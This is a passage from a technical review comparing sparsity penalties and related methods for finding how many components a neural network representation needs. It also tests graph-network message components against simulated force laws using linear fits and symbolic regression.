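If the right number of components is known, the simplest method is to build the network with exactly that many. The loss needs no extra term, so there is no penalty strength to set and the components do not shrink. Every component stays on because the network has no spare ones.

In the particle simulations, Cranmer and colleagues gave the message two or three components to match the force. R² was between 0.947 and 1.000 in all eight simulations for which they report it, including those with charged particles, where the L1 penalty had failed. This method was more reliable for recovering forces, but its test error was higher than that of the L1 network on nine of the twelve datasets. They speculate that a network with spare components may be easier to train in limited time.

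Theory can sometimes determine how many components the message needs. In another version of the experiment, Cranmer and colleagues had the network predict energies instead of forces. An energy is a single number regardless of the number of spatial dimensions, so the message had one component and needed no sparsity penalty.

When the size is unknown, a researcher can train networks of several sizes and look for the size beyond which the error stops falling. Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, point out that each size requires a separate network and that, for more complex systems, the error levels off so gradually that the right size is hard to identify. Guessing too high does not help either, since an ordinary autoencoder with spare latent variables uses all of them.

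### Extra linear layers and weight decay

Zeng and colleagues solve this problem without an L1 term. They start with more latent variables than necessary and insert several square linear layers between the encoder and the latent variables. The loss is

average squared reconstruction error + (λ/2) × (sum of all squared weights)

The inserted layers change how the network trains but not what it can compute, because several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Zeng and colleagues show that, in a simplified autoencoder with only linear layers, the weight matrices decay together towards a solution that uses as few directions as the data require. With n inserted layers, the rate of this decay is proportional to n + 2. Without weight decay, some combinations of weights never decay.

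Here "off" describes a direction in the latent space, not a component. The latent vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1) vary in both components but lie on one line, so they use a single direction. To count the directions in use, Zeng and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the latent vectors after training and examine its singular values, which give the variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The number of singular values not close to zero is the *rank* of the representation, up to rounding error.

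In the simplest test, the data had 20 variables but only five independent directions. With linear layers and weight decay together, the singular values after the fifth fell to about 10⁻¹⁶. Weight decay alone gave nearly the same result as an ordinary autoencoder, and linear layers alone gave a clear but smaller drop.

A harder test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, to describe a pattern along a line of length L = 22. The autoencoder had 20 latent variables, and the singular values dropped after the eighth, in agreement with several earlier analyses. This result held over a wide range of λ and of the number of layers, and failed only when both were large or when there were no extra layers. Zeng and colleagues recommend the optimiser AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's adaptive steps, because Adam with an ordinary squared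 penalty could give spurious results.

Frank, Pughe-Sanford and Grauer (2025) used this autoencoder in *Degree-of-Freedom and Optimization-Dynamic Effects on the Observability of Kuramoto–Sivashinsky Systems* to find out how many measurements are enough to reconstruct the whole pattern. They obtained dimensions of 8, 18 and 28 for L = 22, 44 and 66. According to their analysis, 2d + 1 measurements are enough for a system of dimension d, or 17 for L = 22.

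Weight decay works best when an application needs only the number of directions. It does not make individual components readable, because it favours no particular axes, and ordering the directions by variance gives no reason to expect them to match physical quantities. An L1 penalty is therefore better suited to comparing individual message components with forces.

### Penalising the coefficients of an equation

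The methods so far simplify the representation or the way the network computes it. We can also penalise the equation that describes how the representation changes over time. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, train an autoencoder together with a SINDy model, so that the latent variables z and their equation adapt to each other. The model writes the rate of change of each latent variable as a weighted sum of candidate functions, such as z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂. The loss has four terms:

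1. the squared error in reconstructing the measurements x from z;
2. λ₁ times the squared error in the rate of change of x that the equation implies;
3. λ₂ times the squared error in the rate of change of z;
4. λ₃ times the L1 norm of the equation's coefficients.

They also repeatedly set small coefficients to zero during training.

A zero means that one term is absent from one equation. The Lorenz system shows how this differs from removing a component:

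dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

With three variables and all polynomial terms up to the second degree, the library has ten functions, so the three equations have 30 coefficients. In the Lorenz system, seven of these are nonzero and 23 are zero, but all three variables are still needed. Champion and colleagues therefore fix the number of latent variables before training.

The coefficient penalty can favour variables that make the equations simpler. The Lorenz equations need seven nonzero coefficients in x, y and z, but 13 if we replace x by the mixture u = x + z. A plain bottleneck gives no reason to prefer x over u, which is why the network in *SymTorch* recovered the system only up to an arbitrary linear transformation.

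Rescaling matters here too. If all three latent variables become ten times larger, the coefficients of xy and xz fall from 1 to 0.1, although the equations describe the same motion. The same relative error in the latent variables' rates of change then adds a hundred times as much to the loss, which discourages this rescaling. Shrinking the latent variables reduces that error, but not the error in the measurements' rates of change, which is in the units of the measurements.

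The method suits data recorded over time that a short equation could plausibly describe. It needs a library that contains the right functions, and it needs rates of change, which are hard to estimate from noisy measurements. One response is to use *SINDy* models with *sparse priors*, probability distributions that favour coefficients near zero. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) combines these models with the autoencoder. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a denoising step to the same architecture.

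### Making the weights sparse

A zero weight means that one unit has no direct connection to another. Sparse weights make it easier to trace how a network computes a component, but they do not necessarily reduce the number of components. For example, a layer that copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs needs only 100 of its 10,000 possible weights, so 99% of them are zero, but all 100 outputs still vary.

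Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, rather than using an L1 penalty. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Limiting the number of nonzero weights (the *L0 norm*) sets the amount of sparsity directly and does not shrink the weights that remain. They also kept about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each location.

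To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that still does the task when every other unit is frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and they could interpret all of them. One unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary transformer.

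Gao and colleagues call these weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and sparser models of the same size predicted code less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Weight sparsity is worth these drawbacks if the aim is to understand the computation. In the particle example, however, a researcher can fit a formula to each surviving message component without tracing the weights of the edge function.

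### Sparse weights and signals over several steps

In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) argue that an L1 penalty on single weights constrains the wrong thing. They study recurrent networks, which feed the values of their hidden units back into the network at every time step, so a signal can pass through many connections before it affects the output. Sparse direct connections therefore don't guarantee sparse routes between units. In a ring of four units, each connected only to the next, just four of the 16 possible weights are nonzero, but a signal from any unit can reach every unit within four steps.

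The matrix W of weights describes one step, and its power Wᵏ describes all routes of k steps. Sharma and colleagues add these up as

R = αW + (αW)² + (αW)³ + …

up to a fixed number of steps, with α = 0.8 so that longer routes count less. Their penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R that lead from an input to an output. A small entry means that the input has little total influence on the output along all routes together. It does not mean that there are no routes, because one with a positive product can cancel one with a negative product. Path lasso avoids such cancellation by squaring the path values before adding them.

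In one task the network received 16 noisy inputs in four groups and had to output the average of each group. The routes from inputs to outputs reflected these groups closely and had a correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical optimum, while the weights between hidden units had a correlation of only 0.24. On this task and a variant with intermittent signals, the best network with the route penalty had a lower test error than the best one with an L1 penalty.

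The argument about routes follows from matrix multiplication and holds generally, but the evidence for better performance is weaker. The networks had only 16 hidden units, and the tasks were designed to be modular. Both penalties used strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01, but the same strength may not constrain the network equally under each penalty. The best L1 network used the lowest strength in that range, so a weaker L1 penalty might have performed better.

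None of this applies to an L1 penalty on messages, because that penalty acts on the message's value, which already includes the contributions of every path through the edge function.

### The options compared

| Method | Added to the loss | What "off" means | Main cost | Prefer it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on activations | λ × average L1 norm | A component stays near zero | Shrinkage; rescaling loophole | The number of components is unknown and each should be readable |
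| KL penalty | λ × average KL from a standard Gaussian | A component is pure noise with variance 1 | Noise in every prediction | The latent variables are already random |
| Group penalty on components | λ × sum of group lengths | All values or weights of a component are zero | Shrinkage; groups must be defined in advance | The same components should serve all inputs |
| Path lasso | λ × sum of connection strengths | A component ignores one input | Slow training; number of components fixed | Each component should depend on few inputs |
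| Bottleneck | Nothing | Does not apply | The size must be known or found by trial | Theory gives the number |
| Linear layers with weight decay | (λ/2) × sum of squared weights | A direction has almost no variance | Individual components are not readable | Only the number of dimensions is needed |
| L1 on equation coefficients | λ × L1 norm of coefficients, plus errors in rates of change | An equation lacks a term | Needs rates of change and a suitable library | A short equation should describe the data over time |
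| Limit on nonzero weights | Nothing; small weights are set to zero | Two units have no direct connection | Expensive training; lower accuracy | The computation itself should be traceable |
| Route penalty | λ × total input–output influence | An input has no net influence on an output | Tested only on small recurrent networks | Signals pass through many steps |

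## Setting the strength and deciding which components have survived

An L1 penalty removes a component when the component reduces prediction error by less than it adds to the penalty. Researchers don't know the size of that reduction before training, so they have to find the right penalty strength, λ, by trying several values.

### Training over a range of strengths

The usual procedure is a *strength sweep*:

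1. Train one network without a penalty, then others with λ rising by a factor of about three each time, over several orders of magnitude.
2. Run each network on data that it did not see in training. Record the prediction error, leaving out the penalty term, and count the components that still vary.
3. Plot the error against the count, label each point with its λ, and look for a range of strengths over which the count stays the same.
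4. Repeat with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data.

Soft thresholding lets us work out what to expect in a simple case. Suppose a network has 100 independent components. Two are useful, and without a penalty they would settle at 4 and 2. The other 98 only fit chance patterns in the training data and would settle at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.098, although their ideal value on new data is zero. If the error is half the sum of squared distances from the ideal values, the sweep gives:

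| λ | Surviving components | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.159 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 0.116 |
| 0.03 | 70 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

When the penalty is too weak, many components survive and their number changes with λ. As λ increases and the extra components disappear, the error falls slightly, or stays flat if they did little harm. At intermediate strengths, from λ = 0.098 to λ = 2, the number of surviving components stays at two. When the penalty is too strong, it removes useful components and the error rises steeply.

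But the error rises a hundredfold within that range, between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, entirely because of shrinkage. In a real network the rise would be smaller, because later layers can partly compensate. To limit shrinkage, it makes sense to choose the weakest strength at which the count has settled. Another option is to use the penalty only to select components, then retrain without it while holding the unselected ones at zero, as the path lasso does with connections.

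A stable count can still be wrong. If the weaker useful component had settled at 0.05 instead of 2, it would disappear among the spare ones, and the count would stay at one from λ = 0.098 up to 4. Tan, Liu and Lin's proven guarantee for DeepIn excludes this case by requiring every true non-zero row, column and weight to exceed a constant times λ times the number of parameters in the smallest adequate network. Its limits on λ depend on how closely the network can approximate the true function. A researcher knows neither the constants nor the approximation error, so they can use the theorem to understand why a good range can exist, but not to find it.

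Prediction error alone is a poor guide to λ, because it often hardly changes over a wide range of λ. Fleuret, in *L2 and L1 penalties*, trains an image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits with a squared penalty on its weights. The test error was 0.064 without a penalty and between 0.063 and 0.065 for strengths up to 0.004, then rose to 0.075 at 0.01 and 0.101 at 0.02. The error was lowest at λ = 0.001, but by a margin that another random seed might reverse.

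Researchers should compare the number of surviving components and the error across seeds, not the positions of the survivors, because component 12 in one network may have the same role as component 57 in another. If the number varies between seeds at the same λ, some component probably has a benefit close to the threshold, and researchers should test it individually before counting it.

### Why values of λ do not transfer between papers

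Cranmer et al. and Tan et al. both use an L1 penalty strength of 0.01 for every force law, but this number means something different in each paper's printed formula.

If each message has 100 components whose average absolute value is 0.1, its L1 norm is 10. Cranmer and colleagues sum the absolute values within each message and average over messages, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the loss. Tan and colleagues divide by what they define as the total number of parameters in the messages. If this means every component of every message, they also average over components, and the same λ adds only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. They would need λ = 1 to match the earlier study.

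The notation leaves some doubt about what the divisor in the L1 penalty counts. The formula for the KL penalty uses the same symbol for its divisor but sums over messages and components separately, which makes sense only if the divisor is the number of messages. If the symbol means the same in the L1 formula, the two strengths agree. Anyone reproducing either result should check the size of the penalty term in the running code.

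The two studies also apply weight decay differently. Both set its coefficient to 10⁻⁸, but Cranmer and colleagues multiply this by the sum of the squared weights, while Tan and colleagues multiply it by their average. Tan and colleagues' network has about 430,000 weights, so its weight decay is weaker by about that factor. In the rough estimate from the section on rescaling, weight decay limited how far the network could shrink a component to a factor of about 79. If both averages are taken literally, the limit becomes about 1,300.

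Software libraries have their own conventions for scaling penalties. An example in the documentation for the neural network library Keras, as hosted on CoCalc, applies a penalty of strength 0.01 to a layer's weights and another of the same strength to its outputs. Keras sums the weight penalty over all 25 weights, which gives 0.25. It also sums the output penalty, but then divides it by the number of inputs in the batch.

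Even with identical formulas, the same λ can be strong for one dataset and weak for another, because the scale of the prediction error differs between datasets. In the planar simulations of Cranmer and colleagues, the L1 network had a test error of 0.045 on springs and 52 on charged particles. A penalty term of 0.1 would be more than twice the first error and about 0.2% of the second. A λ of 0.01 may therefore have been too weak for the charges, where the L1 components did not match the force. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the error on charges was 0.94, lower than the 3.4 for the 1/r² attraction, where the L1 penalty worked. Testing a range of λ values on the charged particles would show whether another strength does better.

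### Ranking the components

Deciding which components have survived requires measuring how much each one is used. For networks with an L1 penalty, Cranmer and colleagues compute each component's standard deviation over many messages and sort the components from largest to smallest. Standard deviation is a better measure than average size because a component that always equals 5 does not distinguish one pair of particles from another.

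A constant component can still carry information if objects have different numbers of neighbours, as the clumps in the dark matter data do. If every neighbour sends a 5, the sum is five times the number of neighbours, so the node function can recover that number. The standard deviation of the summed message would reveal such a component, but that of the individual messages would not.

The ranking gives a definite count of surviving components only if it has a clear gap. In the dark matter network, the standard deviation fell by a factor of about a million between the first component and the second, so any cut-off in that gap leaves one component. Without such a gap, as in the autoencoder that Lu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the count depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off.

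For the particles, Cranmer et al. and Tan et al. knew in advance how many components the force has, and they took that many of the top-ranked components. Their fits to the force therefore show what the largest components contain, but not that the other 98 were inactive.

With the Gaussian penalty, where unused components are noise, the standard deviation of the drawn values is no help. That of the means μ would work better, but it ignores how much noise surrounds each mean. Compare two components whose means average zero:

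| | Standard deviation of the mean | Standard deviation of the noise | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Component B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.54 |

Component A's mean varies more than component B's, but A's signal is half its noise, while B's signal is six times its noise. The KL divergence ranks B above A, which is why both studies use it to rank components.

The missing −1 in the printed formulas affects how many components are counted as surviving, but not how they rank. Without it, an unused component scores ½ instead of 0, so a researcher who counted every component with a score clearly above zero would find 100 survivors.

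### Testing a component by ablation

A component's standard deviation is measured before the next layer applies its weights. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.01, while another has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the next layer multiplies it by 10. The first changes the next layer's input by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.5, yet the first ranks higher by standard deviation. An L1 penalty encourages this combination of small components and large weights.

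*Ablation* avoids the problem by measuring a component's effect on the loss:

1. Compute the component's mean over the training messages.
2. Replace its value with that mean in every message, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.
3. Measure how much the prediction error rises on held-out data.
4. Restore the component and repeat with the next one.

The result is the same if the edge function makes a component ten times smaller and the node function makes the corresponding weights ten times larger. Using the mean instead of zero also matters, because setting a component that varies slightly around 5 to zero would shift the node function's input far outside its usual range. The error could then rise even if the variation carried no information.

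A researcher should also fix all the rejected components at their means at the same time. On the planar springs, 98 components that each lowered the error by 0.0005 would look negligible individually, but if their effects added up, fixing them all would raise the error by 0.049, more than the L1 network's entire test error.

In another experiment in the same paper, Tan and colleagues ranked the layers of a 28-layer language model by their effect on its predictions. They replaced part of each layer with short formulas, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. They ranked message components by standard deviation instead.

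Ablation shows how much a trained network relies on a component, which is not the same as whether the task requires it. The difference is visible in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*, a worked example for the software library that Tan and colleagues released. The network learns the function y = 2.5a² − 1.3 sin b from noisy data, where a and b are two of its five inputs. Its first part has 32 output components, which training reduces to two, and a linear layer combines these into a prediction. The demo gives approximate formulas for the two survivors:

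- component 0: −9.2a² + (a + 3.8) sin b
- component 21: 9.1a² − 5.0 sin b

The linear layer multiplies the two components by −0.10 and 0.18. Component 0 has a standard deviation of about 2.8, compared with 0.8 for the prediction, so its size is a poor measure of its contribution.

These numbers imply that fixing component 0 at its mean would add about 0.086 to the mean squared error, nearly fifty times the final training loss of 0.0018, so the component would clearly survive an ablation test. But the demo also lists a formula that reproduces the network's output from component 21 alone, with a mean squared error of 0.00024. Component 0 is therefore almost redundant once the linear layer's weights can change. One component is enough because y is a single number and the layer that computes it is linear. To find out whether a component is necessary, a researcher has to hold it at its mean and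 retrain the later layers.

Tan, Liu and Lin replace the informal cut-off with a statistical test of whether a learned component has any effect on the output. In their simulations, the test detected real components more than 80% of the time while keeping false alarms at the chosen rate. Like their guarantee about the number of components, the test requires the components to be linear combinations of the inputs.

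### Pruning by variance

Tan and colleagues also trained a version of the graph network with no L1 penalty, in which they removed message components during training. The procedure, *pruning*, works as follows:

1. Start with 100 components and set a schedule for how many to keep at each point in training.
2. Pass a random sample of 10,240 data points from the validation set through the edge function, and compute the standard deviation of each component.
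3. Keep the components with the largest standard deviations, as many as the schedule allows, and multiply the others by zero. This is a *mask*.
4. Continue training with the mask in place, and repeat steps 2 and 3 as the scheduled number falls.
5. Stop pruning after 65% of training, and train the remaining components for the other 35%.

The schedule follows half a cosine wave, so it removes components slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Using the formula in the source code of SymTorch, a reduction from 100 components to two goes like this:

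| Share of training completed | Components kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 16% | 85 |
| 33% | 51 |
| 49% | 16 |
| 65% | 2 |

In that code, a masked component can return if its standard deviation rises far enough, because each call to the pruning function ranks all the components by their values before masking and builds a new mask. A masked component no longer affects the prediction, so training stops improving it directly, but its standard deviation can still change because it shares hidden layers with the other components.

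The loss has no L1 term, so pruning does not shrink the components. But pruning ranks components by size, so it can mask a small component that the node function amplifies. Continued training reduces the damage, since the network can move the lost information into the remaining components.

Tan and colleagues say that pruning requires no prior knowledge of the system's dimension and discovers the optimal dimension automatically. This contradicts their appendix, which describes reducing the number of components until it "matches that of the system", or two in these simulations. SymTorch's code also requires the user to enter the final number, with no default, and has no rule for stopping earlier or later based on the prediction error. The two components left in the pruned network are therefore not evidence of the system's dimension, because the user chose that number in advance. The surviving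 messages did have the form of the true force laws, which shows that pruning can put the force into the components it keeps.

In this respect, pruning requires the same information as a bottleneck. Starting training with spare components may be an advantage, but the test errors show little sign of this. Pruning had a lower error than the bottleneck on the 1/r² force (23.77 against 25.25) but a higher error on the other three, including springs (0.23 against 0.16).

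The demo shows why you can't find the right number of components from the loss during such a run either. The average training loss was 0.0025 with 18 components, 0.0022 with 11, 0.0020 with four and 0.0019 with two. Apart from small fluctuations, it fell or stayed level throughout, because the target was never below what the task requires.

A researcher could measure the dimension by pruning to several targets, say one, two, three and four components, and comparing the final errors. For forces in the plane, the error should be much higher with one component than with two, because a sum of single numbers cannot determine a net force with two components. Beyond two, the error should change little. Like a sweep over λ, this sweep over the number of components needs to be repeated with different random seeds.

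## Testing the surviving components against known forces

When a penalty leaves two message components in use, we can check them against the simulated force. The network can mix the x and y parts of the force without changing its predictions, so a fair test must count mixtures as matches. Cranmer and colleagues argue that only mixtures should count, because if the network predicts well and its messages have the right number of components, each component must be a weighted sum of the force components.

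### Why the fit should be linear

For one receiving particle, whose mass we ignore for now, let f be the force from a neighbour, e the message from that neighbour, and N the node function with the receiving particle's own inputs held fixed.

1. The forces add up to the net force, and the network adds up the messages. If it predicts correctly, N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂.
2. If it also predicts correctly when there is only one neighbour, N(e₁) = f₁ and N(e₂) = f₂.
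3. Together these give N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂).
4. A continuous function with this property for all messages is linear, so N multiplies the summed message by a matrix.
5. If the message has as many components as the force, and different messages always give different forces, this matrix has an inverse. Each message is then the inverse matrix times the force.

This is why Cranmer and colleagues tested their message components with the linear fit described in the first section, where an R² of 1 means an exact match.

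A more flexible fit would be too lenient. Under a 1/r² attraction between equal masses, the force on a particle determines its neighbour's relative position, so a message that only copied that position would score perfectly under a flexible fit, even though summing positions does not give a net force.

The linear fit can also be perfect when the components miss part of the force. Components equal to 2f_y and 3f_y would both have an R² of 1, although neither contains the x part of the force. The matrix of fitted weights must therefore also be invertible, which the R² values do not show.

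### Where the argument can fail

No trained network predicts perfectly. If a network's errors are small, we can expect N to be roughly linear over the range of messages that occur in training, but the argument does not apply outside that range.

The argument also assumes correct predictions for any number of particles, but each simulation has either four or eight. If the messages are the right size and the number of neighbours is fixed, a slightly longer argument gives the same result except for a constant. For example, every message can contain the same offset b if the node function subtracts 3b from the sum of three messages. This is why some of the formulas below end in a small constant.

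The number of neighbours matters much more when messages have spare components. Suppose each neighbour has a property a, exerts a force a³, and sends the message (a, a²). If a node has two neighbours and their messages sum to (s, q), the node function can always compute the net force as (3sq − s³)/2. This formula is not linear, and neither message component is a multiple of the force. With a = 1 and a = 2, the sum is (3, 5) and the formula gives the correct force, 9. If we add a third neighbour with a = 1, the sum is (4, 6) and the formula gives 4, but the net force is 10.

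Cranmer, Xu and colleagues called this kind of solution cheating in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), the forerunner of the 2020 study. Their example was an edge function that copies the senders' properties into the message and leaves the node function to compute the forces. They used no sparsity penalty and instead gave the message as many components as the force.

For comparison, they trained networks with larger messages on a 1/r² force in three dimensions, with either four or six bodies, and tested them with other numbers of bodies. The error of these networks rose steeply as bodies were added, while networks with two or three message components performed better. They presumed that the larger messages had allowed some cheating, but did not confirm this by examining the node functions. Adding particles would be a useful second test for a network with an L1 penalty,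 and it does not require knowing the force law.

The remaining assumption, made by fitting all pairs at once, is that every receiving particle has the same matrix. The argument allows the matrix to differ between receiving particles. Suppose the messages are forces divided by the receiving particle's mass. The simulations draw masses from a wide log-normal distribution, with about a third of them below 0.37 or above 2.7. Fitting these messages to the undivided force would give an R² of about 0.37, even though the messages contain all the information the node function requires.

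For the 1/r² force in three dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues report an R² of 0.994 for the bottleneck network, even though the formula they extracted from it contains the sender's mass m₂ but not the receiver's mass m₁. They therefore probably compared the messages with the force per unit of receiving mass. The 2019 paper does so explicitly for the 1/r law, writing the "true force" as m₂/r times the direction.

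The formula for springs also lacks m₁, but the spring force does not depend on mass, so the messages are true forces and the node function has to divide by the mass. In every successful message formula printed in the 2020 study, the network learned the version without the receiving mass.

### The fits in eight simulations

Cranmer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps each for every force law. Besides springs, charges and the two attractions, they used damped springs and a force that is zero at distances below 2. They drew starting positions and velocities from a standard normal distribution and set each charge to 1 or −1. During training they shifted all the particles in a snapshot by the same random amount so that the network learns to use only relative positions.

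They trained the four versions described earlier on each dataset and report R² for eight of the twelve:

| Simulation | No penalty | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
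| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |

The unpenalised and L1 networks have the same architecture and training data, so the penalty accounts for the difference between their columns. In six simulations, the penalty turned components with no visible relation to the force into almost exact linear combinations of the force's components. The KL network did much worse in three dimensions than in two, except in the charge simulations.

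R² gives most weight to the largest forces. In the 1/r² simulations, the force between a pair at distance 0.1 is more than 80 times the force between a similar pair at distance 1, so a high R² mainly shows that the messages are right for close pairs.

### Why the L1 penalty may have failed on charges

On the charged particles in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest test error of the four versions, 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck, 1.2 without a penalty and 4.2 for KL. But the R² between its components and the true force was only 0.002, compared with 0.980 for the bottleneck. A researcher who chose the network with the lowest test error would therefore have chosen one whose components did not recover the force.

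Cranmer and colleagues do not explain this failure. One possible reason is that the matrix can differ between receiving particles. The force between two charges is proportional to q₁q₂/r², and the node function already receives q₁, the charge of the receiving particle. The edge function could therefore send only the sender's electric field, which is proportional to q₂/r² and points along the line between the particles, and the node function could reverse the sign when q₁ is −1.

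For any one receiving particle, these messages would be exactly linear in the force, as the derivation requires. But over all receiving particles, half the messages would have the same sign as the force and half the opposite sign. The two halves would cancel in a single linear fit, and R² would be close to zero, as it was. This would also match the attraction networks, which left out the receiving mass. Fitting the positive and negative receivers separately would test the hypothesis. If it is right, R² should be close to 1 in both groups.

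This hypothesis does not explain why the bottleneck network did include q₁ in its messages. The penalty may also have been too weak for the charges (see the previous section). In that case many of the 100 components would have stayed in use, and their standard deviations would show it.

Cranmer and colleagues recovered a term of 0.0019q₁q₂/r, the correct form for the energy of two charges, from the version of the network that predicts energies, so the charge data are not the obstacle.

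### From a component to a formula

A linear fit to the force requires knowing the force already. To find an unknown law, researchers can use *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits the data accurately. Cranmer and colleagues applied it to 5,000 examples of the message component with the largest standard deviation. They gave the search program both masses, both charges, the differences in position Δx and Δy (and Δz in three dimensions), and the distance r.

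Such programs usually imitate evolution. According to Tan and colleagues, the one they used, PySR, keeps several populations of formulas and repeatedly picks a few at random to compare their accuracy and length. It usually copies the best of these, then changes the copy by replacing an operator, adding or removing a term, or swapping parts with another formula. It occasionally simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants. At the end, it returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

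A longer formula almost always fits a little better, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop. Cranmer and colleagues measured complexity by counting the operators, constants and variables in a formula, with a higher weight for functions such as logarithms. Moving up the list from simple to complex, they gave each formula the score

(drop in the logarithm of the error) / (increase in complexity)

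and chose the formula with the highest score. The table applies this to part of their list for the 1/r force in two dimensions, from the bottleneck network:

| Formula for the message component | Complexity | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8.71Δx/r | 6 | 68.3 | 0.23 |
| −34.8Δx/r² | 8 | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
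| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The rule selects the formula of complexity 16, which has the right form. The ratios Δx/r and Δy/r give the direction to the neighbour, and the remaining factor, m₂/r, is the strength of the attraction per unit of receiving mass. The component mixes the x and y parts of the force, as the derivation allows.

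The rule can select a formula that is missing a part. In the list for the 1/r² force, the highest score by this calculation is 0.44, for −142m₂Δy/r³, which lacks the x part. The formula with both parts scores 0.42 and has about a ninth of the error. The x part has only about an eighth of the weight of the y part in this component, so adding it improves the fit too gradually for the rule to select the formula with both. The whole list is therefore worth reading as well as the selected formula.

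For springs in the plane, the L1 network's largest component gave

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Apart from the small constant and a rounding difference, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The simulated spring has a rest length of 1, and its force along x is f_x = 2Δx(1 − 1/r), with f_y taking the same form in Δy. The component is therefore about 0.30f_x + 0.68f_y. The search recovered the rest length from the messages, without having it as an input.

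This method recovered the force law from the bottleneck network in all eight simulations, from the L1 network in six, from the KL network in four and from the unpenalised network in none. The L1 network again failed on the two simulations of charges.

These counts also depend on the search. Cranmer and colleagues give the KL network on springs in three dimensions as an example of failure, because the program Eureqa returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which omits the rest length. But their results table, made with PySR, lists the same case as a success. They say the two programs gave equivalent results when run for long enough.

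Symbolic regression alone could not replace the network. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw data for six particles, it returned a formula for one particle's acceleration that fitted poorly and made no physical sense. The network helps by splitting the problem into an edge function and a node function. If each function requires a search over a billion candidates, fitting them separately means considering two billion candidates, while fitting them together means considering a billion times a billion.

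### A second experiment, message by message

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with four particles in two dimensions. Their edge and node functions had three hidden layers instead of two, and they added the pruned network described in the previous section. For each network they applied symbolic regression to two message components instead of one and recorded whether each formula had the form of the true law. The table shows how many of the two succeeded:

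| Force law | No penalty | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/r | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Charges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (of 8) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The L1 penalty failed on one charge component, as the earlier study suggested it might, but also on one component for the 1/r² force, where it had worked before. The earlier study used symbolic regression only on the largest component, so it could not have detected a failure in the second that way. However, its R² of 0.990 for this force suggests that both components were good in that network, so the result may vary between training runs or with the number of layers.

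The unpenalised network did much better than in 2020, with four successes, but on springs both of its formulas contained only Δy. Each has the right form, but together they give no information about the force along x, which must reach the node function through some of the other 98 components. This is a real example of the duplicate-component problem described at the start of this section. A researcher who looked only at the largest component would have concluded that the network had learned the spring law and needed no penalty.

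Tan and colleagues' criterion is also generous. One of their examples of success is the L1 network's formula for the 1/r² force:

m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³

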